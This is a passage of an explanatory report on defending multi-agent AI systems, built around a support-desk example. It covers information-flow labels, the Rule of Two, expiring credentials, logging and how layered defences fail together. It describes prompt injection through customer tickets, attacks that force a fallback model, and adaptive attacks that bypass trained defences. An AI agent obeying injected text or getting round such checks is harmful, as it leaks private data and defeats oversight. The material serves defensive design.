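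*SafeFlow* (2026) is less restrictive. It carries warnings about untrusted data across messages and delegated tasks, and delays sensitive actions until it has checked the whole route from source to action.

The arrangement of agents affects how quickly sensitivity labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks with 20 tool calls shared among five agents. When four of the calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls labelled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher if everything went through a central orchestrator than if agents communicated directly, because the orchestrator picked up labels from everything it handled. Connecting every agent to every other avoided this, but it creates more connections to monitor: 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty.

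Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No layout removed the problem entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems still need a safe way to relax labels. The simulation used no language models. It also assumed that agents never drop a label, which probably overstates label creep in a workflow that starts fresh for each task. The support desk's orchestrator is a plain program, so it could forward each result with its own label without mixing them.

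### The Rule of Two

Labels require new software around the agent, whereas a team can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) with a list of permissions. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

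The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers agents that can make changes without sending anything out. An agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. For example, one that reads strangers' text and can post publicly may embarrass its owner without access to private data. Schneider recommends extra monitoring for any agent that has two.

The support desk's planner has all three. The company could split its work so that one session reads the summary and chooses a file, and a new session uploads it. This helps only if very little passes between them. If the first session sends a written explanation, it may include the stranger's text, and then the second session also has untrusted input. If the first session can send only a ticket number and a choice from a list of files already cleared for customers, the stranger can influence the choice but can't write instructions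 for the second session.

Some popular products are hard to build under this rule. A personal assistant that reads incoming email, searches the owner's files and sends replies needs all three properties for almost every message. Asking for approval before each reply satisfies the rule but makes the assistant much less convenient. A research agent that uses both the web and confidential documents would have to finish its web research before opening the documents, then stay off the web.

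### Credentials that expire

The Cline and Binance attackers did most of their damage with stolen tokens, which the Rule of Two doesn't address. A credential that works for one task and then expires limits what a thief can do and for how long. Schneider recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own short-lived credential, separate from the credentials of the person who started it. This also lets the company revoke one agent's access without interrupting the others.

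When a ticket arrives, the support desk's orchestrator could request a credential that permits one upload of a cleared file within the next ten minutes. The credential would be useless to someone who stole it the following day, but a misled planner could misuse it before it expired, so the limits on the file matter as much as the expiry time.

Expiring credentials are awkward for a job that runs overnight or whose access needs become clear only as it runs. The agent must keep requesting more access, and a system that approves every request provides little protection. Some outside services offer only broad permissions. A company using one needs its own component to hold the credential and enforce a narrower limit.

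The service that issues credentials becomes a valuable target, and it can fail. If the desk keeps a permanent key for when that service is down, an attacker who can cause an outage can get the workflow to use that key. That fallback belongs in the inventory with the others.

Expiry also doesn't undo what an attacker has already changed, so a poisoned memory or cache stays poisoned after every token has expired. Saved text should therefore keep its label when an agent reloads it, and the company needs clean versions of memories and settings to restore. Disclosures can also add up over time. GAAP, a system described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks so later decisions can take it into account.

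### What to record

If an attacker uses only valid permissions, no single step need look wrong, so the records have to show how the steps connect. The list of log entries that Schneider recommends covers most of this but leaves out the model that answered, which matters in a workflow with fallbacks. For one upload at the support desk, the main entries might be these:

| Entry | Invented example | What it could reveal |
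|---|---|---|
| Data origin | A stranger's ticket was in the planner's input | Which outside text could have influenced the choice |
| Tool call | Upload of one file, with its fingerprint | Exactly what left the company |
| Policy decision | Allowed, because the label says anyone may read the file | A wrong label or a loose rule |
| Serving model | Second provider, after a rate-limit error | A fallback that somebody may have forced |
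| Credential | Issued for this ticket | Use outside the intended task |

A burst of tickets might use up the first provider's allowance, and the backup model might then publish a file that no customer has ever received. Either log entry could appear on a normal day, but the two together would deserve attention. Someone can connect them only if every component records the same ticket number.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect compromises during normal operation and monitor the whole workflow for them. It recommends recording which documents an agent retrieved and whether those documents had changed, whether a tool's output had the expected form, and when one component's output became another's input. The paper doesn't test this monitoring, so it gives no detection or false alarm rates.

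The logs also need protection, because they contain private data and an attacker may want to alter them. Agents shouldn't be able to write to their own logs directly. Monitoring tends to find a leak after it has happened. Late detection still helps against an attack that takes days, as at Cline, but the support desk can't recall a price list that a stranger has already downloaded.

### Whether defences add up

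A second check adds little protection if it misses the same attacks as the first. An injection that passes a filter probably looks like ordinary business text, so it may pass the next check too.

Two defences can also fail together because of how a team connects them. For example, the support desk's filter might relabel any ticket it classifies as clean as trusted, while the upload tool permits decisions based on trusted data. Each part passes its own test, but when they are combined, one mistake by the filter also makes the upload check ineffective. The team can avoid this integration vulnerability by never letting a filter raise a ticket's trust label. Safeguards that depend on the same provider can also disappear together when the gateway switches to another provider.

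The clearest test against adaptive attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by Nasr and colleagues. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its attacks bypassed a combination of two defences 100 per cent of the time, and bypassed 12 others with similar ease. One of the two, StruQ, trains a model to separate instructions from data. The other, an instruction hierarchy, trains it to give some sources priority. Both depend on the same model behaving as it was trained to, so it isn't surprising that one attack could defeat both.

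The added check on tool results in Anthropic's coding tests helped a great deal but didn't stop every attack. Natanzi and Tang likewise conclude that defences that each protect a single point rarely combine well.

A better combination uses defences that fail for different reasons. Persuasive wording might defeat a filter, but it has no effect on a rule that compares a file's fingerprint with a list. The rule can miss an unlabelled document, which a filter for confidential material might catch. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly recommends using information-flow control in addition to minimal permissions. To test whether combining such layers adds protection, a team can disable each one in turn and attack what remains. Zhou and colleagues did this by assuming that the model had already failed.

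### Government guidance

The most cautious recommendation in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The support desk's planner would probably not qualify, because it can open internal documents. The guidance is not legally binding. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 as joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

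One of its scenarios is close to the support desk. A company gives an agent that handles support tickets a scheduling component from another supplier, with broad access that the company checks only at start-up. An attacker compromises the component and uses the old authorisations to reach account functions, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. For connected components like these, the guidance recommends that organisations:

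- give each agent its own cryptographic identity and refuse any agent missing from a trusted register
- authenticate every call between agents, and check permission for each request at a central decision point
- separate agents by function, with strict controls on handoffs between them
- use credentials that expire when the job ends, and put a time limit on delegated authority
- allow only approved tools and versions
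- keep unified logs of exchanges between agents

These measures mostly limit which components can call each other, and for how long. They do less to stop a legitimate agent from passing on a stranger's instruction, because the agent's identity and permissions would be valid. The guidance advises validating what tools return and considering how far to trust each data source, but it doesn't describe how to carry labels between agents.

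In a follow-up statement on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again warned of failures that cascade across connected systems. The recommendations in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* include strict controls on interactions between systems.

The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. It also recommends failover and "graceful degradation", so that a system keeps working in part when something breaks. Both are sensible, but they can conflict, and the guidance doesn't explain how to check that a backup keeps the protections of the component it replaces. The support desk would have to choose between stopping and using a backup at each step. For instance, it could let the reader continue on a second model but hold uploads until the scanner is working again.
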